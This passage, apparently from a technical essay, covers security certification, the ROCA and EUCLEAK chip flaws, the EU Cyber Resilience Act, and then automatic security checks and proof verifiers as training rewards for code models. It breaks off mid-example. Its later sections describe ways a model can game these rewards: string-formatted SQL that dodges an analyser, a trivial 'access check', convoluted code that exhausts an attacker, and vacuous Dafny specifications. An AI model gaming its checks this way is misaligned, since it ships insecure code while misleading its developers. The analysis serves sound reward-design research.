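| DO-178C | The developers gave the aviation authority acceptable evidence that they met every objective for the software's level. |
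| ISO 27001 | This organisation has a working system for managing information security risks within a stated scope. |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | In an accountant's opinion, the controls that this company described worked during the stated period. |

A company could meet ISO 27001 and still ship the original `handle_message`. The auditor would check that the company has a process for reviewing code, and might look at some review records, but wouldn't search the code for overflows.

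### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia published ROCA, an attack on keys generated by chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. According to the research group's own account, CRoCS's *ROCA*, the flaw dates to 2012 at the latest and was present in devices certified under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria at EAL5+.

An RSA key pair depends on two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$. Their product $N=pq$ is public, and anyone who can split $N$ back into $p$ and $q$ can forge the owner's signatures. To find primes quickly, Infineon's library tried only numbers of the form

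$$p=k\cdot M+(65537^{a}\bmod M),$$

where $M$ is the product of the first few dozen primes, or the first 126 for a 2048-bit key. The library chose $k$ and $a$ at random, but for such a key this leaves at most about $2^{308}$ possible values of $p$, compared with more than $2^{1000}$ primes of that size.

Even $2^{308}$ values are far too many to try, so the researchers used a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. It finds $p$ quickly if the attacker knows the remainder of $p$ on division by a number larger than about $N^{1/4}$. They found a divisor $M'$ of $M$ that is large enough for this but allows only a few possible remainders. The attack then takes three steps:

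1. Guess $a$ modulo the number of distinct powers of 65537 modulo $M'$, which gives a possible remainder of $p$.
2. Use Coppersmith's method to look for a $p$ with that remainder that divides $N$.
3. If there is none, try the next guess.

For a 2048-bit key, this takes at most about $2^{34}$ guesses. The researchers estimated the worst case at 141 processor-years, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing time. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) stresses that an attacker needs only the victim's public key.

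Ordinary functional tests could not have revealed the flaw, because the numbers were prime and the signatures were valid. But it is easy to detect once someone knows the pattern. Since 65537 leaves a remainder of 10 on division by 11, every power of it leaves 1 or 10. So $p$, $q$ and $N$ also leave 1 or 10, whereas a normal key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Repeating the check with other small primes identifies a weak key with near certainty. The researchers discovered the pattern by studying keys the chips produced, without access to Infineon's code.

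Certificates were of limited use in identifying who had the faulty chips. Estonia had issued about 750,000 affected identity cards. Janovsky and colleagues describe a memo sent to EU governments on 20 June 2017 that named two products and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library. More than a hundred certificates refer to the chips in those products, but the certificate for Estonia's card doesn't, because the card used a different chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with the cards. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), Estonian officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

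### EUCLEAK: a leak that survived about 80 evaluations

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, which describes another flaw in Infineon's chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis. *EUCLEAK* quotes Infineon's description of the chip family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+. The family is common in security tokens, small devices that people use to log in.

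The flaw affects ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. To sign a message with hash $h$, the chip draws a new secret number $k$, computes a public number $r$ from it, and then uses its private key $d$ to compute

$$s=k^{-1}(h+rd)\bmod n,$$

where $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can work out the private key:

$$d=r^{-1}(sk-h)\bmod n.$$

Infineon's library computed $k^{-1}$ with Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions whose number and size depend on $k$, so the code wasn't constant-time. The library first multiplied $k$ by a random number to disguise it, but that number was short enough for an attacker to try every possible value. Roche opened a YubiKey (a popular token), measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed, and recovered the key. An attacker needs the token itself and specialised equipment, so most owners face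 little risk. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group set out to reproduce the attack for a client.

If 80 evaluations had been independent searches, each with a 10% chance of finding the leak, the probability that all of them would miss it would have been $0.9^{80}$, or about 0.02%. So either each search had a much smaller chance of finding it, or the searches overlapped heavily. Overlap is likely because the products shared a library and the Common Criteria lets laboratories build on earlier evaluations of the same component. Many certificates for related products are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem.

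A certified chip from another manufacturer, NXP, had a similar leak, which NinjaLab used in 2021 to extract keys from Google's Titan token. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the German security agency BSI had to recertify some products after EUCLEAK, and these met the criteria only with updated software. Owners of older YubiKeys can't install such an update, so they have to replace the token to remove the flaw.

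### "Without known exploitable vulnerabilities"

Legislators who want secure products also have to choose a duty that someone can check. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Where the maker's risk assessment finds the requirement applicable, a product must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". If $K(t)$ is the set of vulnerabilities known at time $t$, the product $P$ has to satisfy

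$$\forall v\in K(t)\quad v \text{ is not exploitable in } P.$$

This is still a universal claim, but it covers a finite list. A maker can go through the list by comparing the product's components with public vulnerability databases, and the Act requires an inventory of at least the components the product uses directly.

"Exploitable" means that an adversary could effectively use the vulnerability "under practical operational conditions", so whether a vulnerability is exploitable depends on a threat model. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* explain that products for critical infrastructure may have to withstand state-backed attackers, while consumer products can use a different threat model. Makers supply much of the threat model and so help set the standard for their own products, as with a Security Target, although the Act also obliges them to consider unintended uses they could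 reasonably foresee.

The Act defines "exploitable" but not "known", and a maker might hope to stay ignorant by not looking. Other provisions make this harder. Makers have to test their products regularly, accept reports from outsiders and fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period. The timetable in the official text is:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
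| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities |

The main date had not moved by September 2026, when the reporting duty began. A maker who learns that attackers are using a vulnerability has 24 hours to send a warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) adds that makers don't have to report a vulnerability if there is no evidence that anyone has exploited it. On 27 July 2026, the Commission published guidance that Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes as non-binding but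 likely to shape enforcement.

The Commission may go further and require a European certificate for a few critical categories, including smart cards, where certification did not detect the ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists another legal act, planned for the last quarter of 2026, on when a certificate from the EU's version of the Common Criteria counts as evidence of compliance.

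### Whether certificates help buyers

Vendors must do a minimum of work to get a certificate. Patel describes evaluators who test whether a device rejects broken security credentials, or who find that it supports only nine of the twelve encryption options listed in its Security Target. Searching public sources also catches known flaws in old components if the vendor discloses which components it uses. These checks are worthwhile even if they find no unknown flaws.

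The Security Target is public, so a careful buyer can see what the vendor assumed. Shapiro could criticise the Windows certificate because the assumption about friendly users was written down. Most uncertified products have no such document.

Liability is a further argument, though it applies more to law than to certificates. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). A court can't easily punish a company for lacking perfect security, but it can establish whether the company ignored a published flaw.

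The case against certificates is that buyers see the word "certified" and rarely read the documents behind it. They may run the product in a configuration the laboratory didn't test, perhaps because the instructions for the tested one are in a separate manual they have never seen. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, so laboratories have a commercial reason not to be the strictest. Patel's account draws on one evaluator's experience between 2019 and 2021 and doesn't estimate how common these problems are, but the incentives follow from how the scheme works.

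These criticisms are mostly about how people read certificates, and clearer labels could address some of them. A harder problem is that a certificate applies to only one version of a product. When the vendor releases a security patch, a customer who must use certified products can either install it and run an uncertified version, or stay on the certified version, which still has the flaw.

Vendors can carry a certificate over to a new version through a maintenance update if the change is minor. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to ensure it stayed switched off.

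AI models make this problem worse because they find flaws much faster than laboratories can evaluate new versions. If an evaluation takes six months, a product that needs a security patch every three months will be two patches behind when it is certified, and one that needs a patch every week will be 26 behind. Mozilla's 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026 suggest that some products are already closer to needing weekly patches. Customers who insist on the certified version would then run software with dozens of published flaws, and each published fix helps attackers work out how to exploit the older version.

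The legal duty is better suited to faster discovery, because it refers to what is known at the time and continues after the sale. But it becomes more demanding as $K(t)$ grows, and the lack of a definition of "known" matters more. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by early November 2026 had no patch yet. If a manufacturer builds one of the affected libraries into a router, Anthropic and the library's maintainers know about the flaw, but the manufacturer may not. Regulators will have to decide whether such a flaw counts as known, and whether a manufacturer can plead ignorance of a flaw that a cheap scan with a public model would have found.

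Certification bodies could certify how a vendor handles flaws, since that process doesn't change with each patch. The Common Criteria already has optional requirements of this kind. From such a certificate, a buyer would learn how quickly to expect a repair, but less about the version on sale today.

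## Incomplete security checks as training rewards

Evaluations that take months can't serve as training rewards, so developers use automatic checks that sometimes pass a flawed program. The main options are:

| Check | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser, which inspects code without running it | The code matches none of the tool's rules | The code matches a rule, though the alarm may be false | No model needed, but thorough tools are slow | Flaws that no rule describes |
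| Fuzzing with sanitizers | No generated input triggered a detectable error | A real error, with an input that reproduces it | Processor time, from seconds to years | Rare inputs, leaks within a buffer, missing permission checks |
| Learned judge | A model considers the code safe | A model suspects a flaw, but may be wrong | One model reply per program | Flaws the model doesn't recognise |
| Attacking model with a budget | This attacker found no witness within the budget | A witness that anyone can run again | Many model replies, plus a run for each attack | Flaws beyond the attacker's skill or budget |
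| Size of the exposed attack surface | Outsiders can reach less code | Outsiders can reach code they don't need, which may be harmless | Mapping the code and rerunning its tests | Flaws in code that must stay reachable |

An empty program passes all of these checks, since it contains no flaws and exposes no code. A developer who rewards security therefore has to reward useful behaviour too, usually by running functional tests.

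### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 40% of the programs a model writes are secure, and a check catches 70% of the insecure ones and never flags a secure one. Out of 1,000 programs, the 400 secure ones pass, along with 180 of the 600 insecure ones. So 580 programs pass, and 69% of those are secure.

Training then makes the model pass the check more often, which it can do by writing secure programs or by writing flaws that the check misses. For example, a static analyser may look for SQL injection by searching for queries that use `+` to add a visitor's text. A model that learns to insert the text with a formatting function, which still allows injection, earns the same reward as one that learns to use parameterised queries.

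If changes like this reduce the catch rate to 20% while the share of secure programs stays at 40%, the check passes 480 of the 600 insecure programs. Only 400 of the 880 passing programs are then secure, or about 45.5%, compared with 40% of all programs. The pass rate has risen from 58% to 88%, so a developer who looked only at the reward would think the model had become much safer.

Most checks also raise false alarms. If $s$ is the share of secure programs, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of secure programs that the check wrongly rejects, then

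$$\Pr(\text{secure}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{s(1-f)}{s(1-f)+(1-s)(1-c)}.$$

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, measured these rates on CWEval, a set of 119 programming tasks with tests for both function and security. The static analyser CodeQL caught 34% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. If 40% of programs were secure to begin with, a pass from CodeQL would raise the probability that a program is secure to only 45%, even before training had taught a model to avoid triggering its rules. When the language model GPT-5.2 judged source code, it caught 72% of the insecure cases but also rejected half of the secure ones, so a pass from it would raise the probability to 54%.

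### A security penalty that never applied

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used a static analyser as part of a reward. They trained a small language model to solve programming-contest problems in Python, and scored each program with

$$R=0.6\,R_{\text{func}}+0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}.$$

The functional score $R_{\text{func}}$ gives partial credit. A program gets 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints something, and more for each test it passes. The security score $R_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 unless the analyser Bandit reports a risky construct, such as `eval`, which runs text as code.

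A pilot evaluation compared four versions of the model on 20 problems each. Bandit reported nothing for any of the programs, so the security term added the same 0.4 to every score. Many of the programs could not have done harm because they did not run. Before reinforcement learning, 55% were not valid Python, and 40% still weren't in the best trained version. That version passed at least one test on one problem, and the others passed none.

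Sijwali and Saha also tested three larger models before training, and the more capable ones had slightly worse security scores:

| Model | Programs that passed all tests | Programs with no security findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 14.3% | 96.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 7.6% | 99.5% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 1.3% | 99.7% |

With only three models, this could be a coincidence. But programs that do very little have few opportunities to do something dangerous, and contest problems rarely involve databases, passwords or other people's files. The pilot shows that the training software works, but it can't show whether a Bandit penalty makes code more secure.

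### Rewards from a learned judge

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* gives three reasons against using static analysers as training rewards. They cover a limited set of weaknesses and languages, they are too slow to check thousands of programs per training step, and many need code that compiles, while a model often writes only a single function. Its system, SecCoderX, uses a learned judge with 8 billion parameters instead.

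Its developers started from existing collections of vulnerable code and had a language model write 24,000 programming tasks likely to lead to similar mistakes. The tasks cover 24 weaknesses and five programming languages. During training, the judge receives each program along with the weakness its task was meant to provoke. This makes the judge more accurate, but if the task targets SQL injection, a program that avoids it may still earn the full security reward despite containing a path traversal flaw.

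Across four test collections, the judge flagged 81% of the vulnerable code on average, and 59% of the code it flagged was vulnerable. If half of the code in those collections was vulnerable, the judge also flagged about 56% of the safe code. It performed slightly better overall than the much larger GPT-4.1, but its errors mean that training often penalizes the model for writing safe code.

The developers knew that the judge would approve of empty code, so they added rewards for resembling the program that the model would have written before training. One depends on length and the other on structure. With all the terms combined, typical scores are:

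| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Judged secure, with about the same length and structure as the original | close to 8 |
| Judged vulnerable, with about the same length as the original | 2 |
| Empty | −3 |

Checking code for resemblance takes less computation than running functional tests, but it misses some serious mistakes. The structural comparison ignores variable names, so a permission check that looks up the file's owner instead of the person requesting it counts as unchanged, and the judge would have to catch the error.

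Training improved the models modestly. The developers measured an effective safety rate, which counts a secure program only to the extent that it also works. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. The paper calls this an improvement of about 10%, which is correct in relative terms. ProSec, an earlier method, had reduced the same model's rate to 20.5%, mainly by making its programs work less often.

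On CWEval alone, that model gained 1.4 points, or fewer than two of the 119 tasks, and another model's rate fell by 0.9 points. Removing the judge from the reward reduced the share of secure programs by about 6 points, so the judge did help. But its average recall of 81% was measured on code that other people had written, and the developers don't report how well it detected flaws in the trained model's programs.

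### Reported security and tested security

Le and colleagues compared what checks report with what hidden tests find. Their own system, FALCON, gives language models narrower tasks than judging a whole program:

1. An attacking model writes probes, which are short scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs. It doesn't state what the correct result would be.
2. FALCON runs each probe in an isolated environment and records what the program does.
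3. Fixed rules look for a crash or one of 21 kinds of violation in the record. For example, a probe may plant a marked file outside the permitted folder, and a rule reports path traversal if the program returns its contents.
4. A language model judges only the records that the rules leave undecided.

Each reported violation therefore comes with a witness that a developer can replay. A probe can produce a false witness by opening the marked file directly and printing its contents. FALCON rejects a probe if the probe replaces the code it is supposed to test, or if the record doesn't show that this code caused the violation. In one set of experiments, FALCON rejected 11% of 24,515 probes.

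The first comparison didn't train a model. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a program for each CWEval task, received feedback from one of four checks, and revised the program for up to five rounds. Le and colleagues recorded how much the share of programs that passed each check rose, and how much the share that passed CWEval's hidden tests for function and security changed:

| Source of feedback | Change according to the check | Change on the hidden tests |
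|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacking model that also states the correct results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The model that read the code reported a large improvement, but the hidden tests did not confirm it. An attacking model that must state the correct results can get them wrong, and the author may then break working code to pass an incorrect test.

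The second comparison used reinforcement learning. Le and colleagues trained two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder on 655 tasks. Half of the reward came from functional tests and half from a security check. This table gives the share of 164 new tasks for which the model's first program passed hidden tests of both kinds:

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
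| REAL, a static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM, a learned judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and one of the other two | 52.0% to 57.3% | 70.9% to 77.3% |

All the models earned more reward as training went on, but the smaller model's results on the hidden tests eventually got worse when its only security reward was REAL or SecCodePRM. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Averaging the two rewards didn't prevent it, perhaps because both depend on the program's text. Adding FALCON helped, and the combination was better than FALCON alone.

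FALCON's training reward was simpler than the version that gave feedback. An attacking model wrote the probes only once, before training, to save computing. A program also received the full security score unless a fixed rule found a violation, even if every probe had failed to test it. Le and colleagues chose this scoring so that false alarms wouldn't teach the model to write overcautious code. However, it rewards code that the probes can't reach, and they acknowledge that a model could specialise in passing a fixed set of probes.

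The gains were much smaller on SusVibes, a set of 186 realistic tasks in which a model has to change an existing Python project. The changes average 172 lines, compared with 10 in CWEval. With FALCON's feedback from up to five rounds of attacks, the share of GPT-5.4's changes that passed the security tests rose from 20% to 25%. The other three models gained between 3 and 5 percentage points.

### Training an author against an attacker

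FALCON's attacking model didn't learn during the experiments, but a developer can train both sides. One model writes programs and another tries to break them. The attacker's task is a search for witnesses, so a machine can score it reliably. Let $A_b(P)$ be the set of inputs that the attacker $A$ tries on the program $P$ with the budget $b$. The attacker earns a reward if one of those inputs causes a violation, and the author earns its security reward if

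$$\forall x\in A_b(P)\;\forall s\le S\quad \neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

where $S$ is the time limit for each run. This has the same form as the claim that the program is safe, but it covers only the inputs that the attacker tried. The reward means "not broken by this attacker at this cost".

That can mean very different things. Le and colleagues let several attackers loose on programs that GPT-5.4 had written for CWEval, and counted the tasks for which at least one probe revealed a violation:

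| Attacker | One probe | 10 to 20 probes requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 40% |

An author would have earned the security reward on at least 83% of these tasks if the weakest attacker had tested the programs, and on 60% if the strongest attacker had tested the same programs with the larger budget. GPT-5.4's success rate was still rising at the largest budget, so 60% probably overestimates how many programs were secure.

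If the attacker improves during training, the author has to remove flaws that earlier attackers missed, and a program that survives its attacks is more likely to be secure. The score may fall while the programs improve, so to measure progress, a developer needs a separate attacker that stays the same and is not used in training.

However strong the attacker becomes, surviving its attacks doesn't prove that code has no vulnerabilities, because the attacker may have missed some. The author and the attacker may also share blind spots, especially if both are copies of the same model, as they were in FALCON's feedback experiments. If neither recognises timing leaks as flaws, the author can keep writing them without losing reward.

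An author could also learn to defeat the attacker without removing the flaw. Convoluted code might use up the attacker's budget, and a function that fails to load outside the full program might make every probe inconclusive. Counting inconclusive attacks as failures would discourage this, but would also penalize authors for secure programs that are hard to test.

The attacker used in training is weaker than real attackers because of cost. According to Help Net Security, finding a vulnerability worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars with Claude Mythos Preview. At even $2,000 each, checking the 25,000 attempts in one step of a training run like Xiaomi's would cost $50 million. Most generated programs are much smaller than the projects behind the few-thousand-dollar estimate and need less searching. But a criminal who has chosen one valuable target can spend far more on it than a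 developer can spend on each program in training.

### Reducing what an attacker can reach

The checks described so far are meant to find flaws. A developer can also reduce the harm from undiscovered flaws by limiting the attack surface, which is the code that strangers can reach. In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, Rohlf (2026) argues that a defender learns nothing about the remaining vulnerabilities by fixing even a critical one, but that restricting access to code makes all of its flaws harder to exploit. The security researcher Halvar Flake calls this approach "the one thing that reliably works", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*.

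Rohlf's team at Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the projects together contain more than 5 million lines of code and 3,842 settings relevant to security. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Claude found 493 issues of three kinds: code that the default settings expose for no reason, code that runs before a security check that should come first, and settings that weaken each other.

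Eleven of the projects were meant to restrict functions to logged-in users, but all eleven mistakenly left some code reachable without logging in. Anthropic says none of these findings was immediately exploitable on its own. Claude also found 162 combinations of settings that the programs accepted without a warning or an explanation of their combined effect, and 94 of these disabled a security control. In four unrelated projects, an administrator could block a computer by name, but the block stopped working if another setting prevented the server from looking up names. The server then compared the blocked name with a numerical address, found no match and let the computer connect.

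The most detailed case is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. It contained about 4,500 lines of experimental code for ML-DSA-44, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. OpenSSH read a key before checking whether its type was allowed, so a stranger could make the server process an ML-DSA-44 key even if the administrator had excluded the method.

Version 10.5 moved the check earlier. Claude then found that a client could lie about its key type, and that certificates offered another route to signature code that the settings should have blocked. Version 10.6 put the checks inside the code that reads the key. With these changes, strangers can reach about a fifth less OpenSSH code in a default build before logging in.

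The benefit depends on how many flaws the reachable code contains. If flaws are spread evenly and independently, and strangers can reach $\mu$ of them on average, the probability that they can reach at least one is $1-e^{-\mu}$. Removing a fifth of the reachable code reduces $\mu$ by a fifth:

| Average number of reachable flaws | Chance of at least one before | Chance of at least one after |
|---|---|---|
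| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% |

So the change hardly hinders a determined attacker if the remaining code has many flaws, but it helps noticeably if flaws are rare. The actual benefit for OpenSSH may be larger, because new code tends to have more flaws per line than old code, and the ML-DSA-44 code was experimental.

A smaller attack surface is little evidence that the remaining code is secure. Root.cz's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 řeší kritickou zranitelnost systémů s musl libc* reports that the OpenSSH project had to work around a critical vulnerability in password logins on some Linux systems, including Alpine Linux. The cause was outside OpenSSH, so counting OpenSSH's reachable lines could not have revealed it. The recommended emergency measure was to disable password logins, which also reduces the attack surface.

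As a training reward, the amount of exposed code would be easy to compute and easy to reduce without making anyone safer. A model could delete features, move code into a separate library that the measurement doesn't count, or replace a thousand lines of code with a table of data that a short interpreter carries out. It could also add a check that anyone can pass:

```c
if (msg[0] != 1) return;    /* "access check" */
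parse_everything(msg);
```

If the measurement counts the code that runs before the first check, this line reduces the count to almost nothing. An attacker only has to start the message with a 1.

Anthropic guards against harmful reductions by comparing the modified program with the original. When Claude restricts code that the default settings expose, both versions must give identical results on the project's own tests and on a second set that examines the program from outside. People review any restriction that would change behaviour under other settings. The comparison prevents a model from deleting features that the tests use, but not other features. It also doesn't expose the false access check if every test message starts with a 1.

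OpenSSH 10.5 contained a similar but unintentional mistake: its new check relied on information the client supplied about its own key. A measurement based on the check would have recorded an improvement even though strangers could still reach the code. A better reward would count the restricted code as closed only if an attacking model tried to reach it and failed. An input that gets past the check would then be the witness, and a machine could confirm it by running it, but a failed attempt would again depend on the attacker's skill and budget.

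## Proof checkers as training rewards

Scanners, fuzzers and judge models all pass some flawed programs, and training steers a model towards the flaws they miss. A sound verifier never passes a program that breaks its specification, so its catch rate is 1 and every program that passes is correct, though only in the sense that it meets its specification. Rejecting correct programs wastes attempts but doesn't make a pass less reliable, and neither does training, as long as the verifier has no bugs.

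A model also can't pass a verifier by luck. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 1, 2] and [7, 5]. A program that always returns the first number passes both tests. A verifier would reject it, because the specification requires that, for every possible list, no number in the list exceed the result.

Checking a proof takes little time compared with finding it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a training run in which scoring, including every call to the verifier, took less than a fifth of the time. Generating programs and updating the model took the rest.

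The main drawback is that a verifier only returns pass or fail. A proof that lacks one invariant gets the same reward as text that isn't a program at all, so when all of a model's attempts fail, the reward doesn't indicate which came closest.

### A training loop built on a verifier

Ma and colleagues get around this by using the verifier's error messages. They took tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs with specifications and proofs, and SWE-Proof, a collection of 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects, such as a web framework. Each SWE-Proof task includes a small Python program that models the behaviour a fix requires, which the verifier Nagini can check. Dafny's verifier and Nagini both rely on solvers, so a pass from either depends on more trusted code than a pass from a small proof checker.

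In the main task, the model receives a specification and an empty program, and has to write the code and the annotations that prove it correct. One round of training works like this:

1. The model gets up to 20 turns. In each turn it can run the verifier, run the program, check that it has broken no rules, ask for help with the proof, or submit.
2. When it submits, the verifier lists the proof obligations it couldn't establish. These are the individual statements that together make up the proof, such as "this index is in range".
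3. A second model, trained beforehand only to write proof annotations, replaces the annotations in the submission with its own. The training program scores both versions and keeps the better score.
4. The largest model makes eight attempts at each task. Training makes an attempt's text more likely if its score $r_i$ is above the group's average, in proportion to $A_i=(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$.

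If the reward were 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, eight failed attempts would all equal the average, and the model would learn nothing from them. Ma and colleagues give partial credit instead. They sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. Let $N_c$ be the number of obligations in category $c$, $e_c$ the number that fail, and $w_c$ the category's weight. Over the categories that occur in the task, the partial credit is

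$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c},\qquad r_c=\frac{\max(0,\,N_c-e_c)}{N_c}.$$

Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety obligations, the two classes have weights 1 and 0.5, and a submission fails one postcondition. Then $\Omega=(1\times 0.5+0.5\times 1)/1.5\approx 0.67$. The task fixes the counts $N_c$, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy obligations, such as an invariant that is always true.

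The final score adds a bonus of 2 for a complete proof, subtracts 1 for changing the specification, and subtracts 3 for assuming something that needed a proof. The bonus requires an honest proof of the original specification. This produces a clear order:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
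| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumed obligation | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 626 DafnyBench programs and tested it on 124 others. They compared their reward with two alternatives:

| Training | Test programs written and proved |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 53.2% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 71.0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 93.5% |

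On SWE-Proof, training with partial credit raised the share from 56.3% to 100%. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6% on DafnyBench and 97.3% on SWE-Proof. The four smaller models gained 8 to 13 points on DafnyBench. Training the 35-billion-parameter model on Dafny also raised its score on Rust programs for the verifier Verus from 17.2% to 36.6%, so the model had learned more than Dafny's conventions.

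The results are probably a little too favourable, because Ma and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model by its score on the test programs. The run with a reward of 1 or 0 also used a weaker helper model, which was trained with that same reward. But training with partial credit reached 88.7% without a helper, so most of the gap can't be due to the weaker helper.

A perfect score on SWE-Proof doesn't mean that the model can fix the Python projects. In a further experiment, the model had to submit a patch to the real project along with the proved program. The verifier checked only the program, and the patch had to pass the project's own tests, which the model couldn't see. In the last evaluation, 95 of the 109 programs verified but only 79 patches passed, so in at least 16 cases the model completed a proof about the small program but didn't fix the project.

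### What current models can prove

A model needs some successes to learn from, and scores on benchmarks for verified code have risen quickly. Ye and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on the 189 Lean tasks in *VERINA*, and it proved given code correct in 4.9% of them. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's system settled 96.8% of the tasks by proving 160 statements and showing that another 23 were false. One false statement was about a function that picks the most frequent numbers in a list. The code didn't follow the specification's rule for ties, as the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 shows.

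Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) claims a score of 100% on VERINA and says the benchmark's creators confirmed it. Since 23 of the statements were false, the score must either count disproofs or refer to corrected tasks. When the model must write both the code and the proof, the best result in *P³* (2026) is 74.6%, from Claude Opus 4.7.

CLEVER, with 161 tasks in Lean, also requires the model to write the specification. That specification counts only if the model proves it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. The first systems completed one task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, raised this to 59 and then examined the failures. They judged 80 of the hidden specifications to be wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. When Sosso and colleagues instead accepted any valid reading of the task, Claude Opus 4.6 completed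 151 of the 157 tasks that were possible.

VeriContest consists of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved solutions to all of them correct, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. Their company makes the verifier. They used Lean proofs and many attempts, whereas the original score of 14% was for a single attempt in Verus. Under the benchmark's Verus rules, the same model solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

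*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection, with 12,504 specifications for which a model has to write both code and proof. The only overall scores on it appear to be those published at its release. Some of its tasks can't be solved, because Bursuc and colleagues kept incomplete and contradictory specifications for research on repairing them. They also report that results on existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a score of 92.7% for one system on all of DafnyBench.

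| Benchmark | What the model writes | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof | 4.9% | 100% |
| VERINA | Code and proof | not given | 74.6% |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proof | 0.6% | 37% by its own rules, 96% with any valid specification |
| VeriContest | Proof | 14% | 100%, under different rules |
| DafnyBench | Proof annotations | 68% | 93% to 96% |
| Vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean | no newer overall score |

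Most of these tasks are single functions. They show that many models can now earn the reward on small programs, but provide less evidence about large ones.

### Earning the reward without doing the work

A typical specification says that if a precondition is true of the input $x$, a postcondition is true of the program's result $P(x)$:

$$\forall x\;\bigl(\mathrm{Pre}(x)\Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x,P(x))\bigr).$$

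This is true of every program that finishes if $\mathrm{Post}$ is always true. In Dafny, `ensures` introduces a postcondition, and the verifier accepts this sorting function:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
    ensures |b| >= 0              // no length is negative
{ b := []; }
```

The formula is also true of every program if $\mathrm{Pre}$ is always false. The keyword `requires` introduces a precondition, and no number meets this one, so the verifier accepts a write that may be far outside the buffer:

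```dafny
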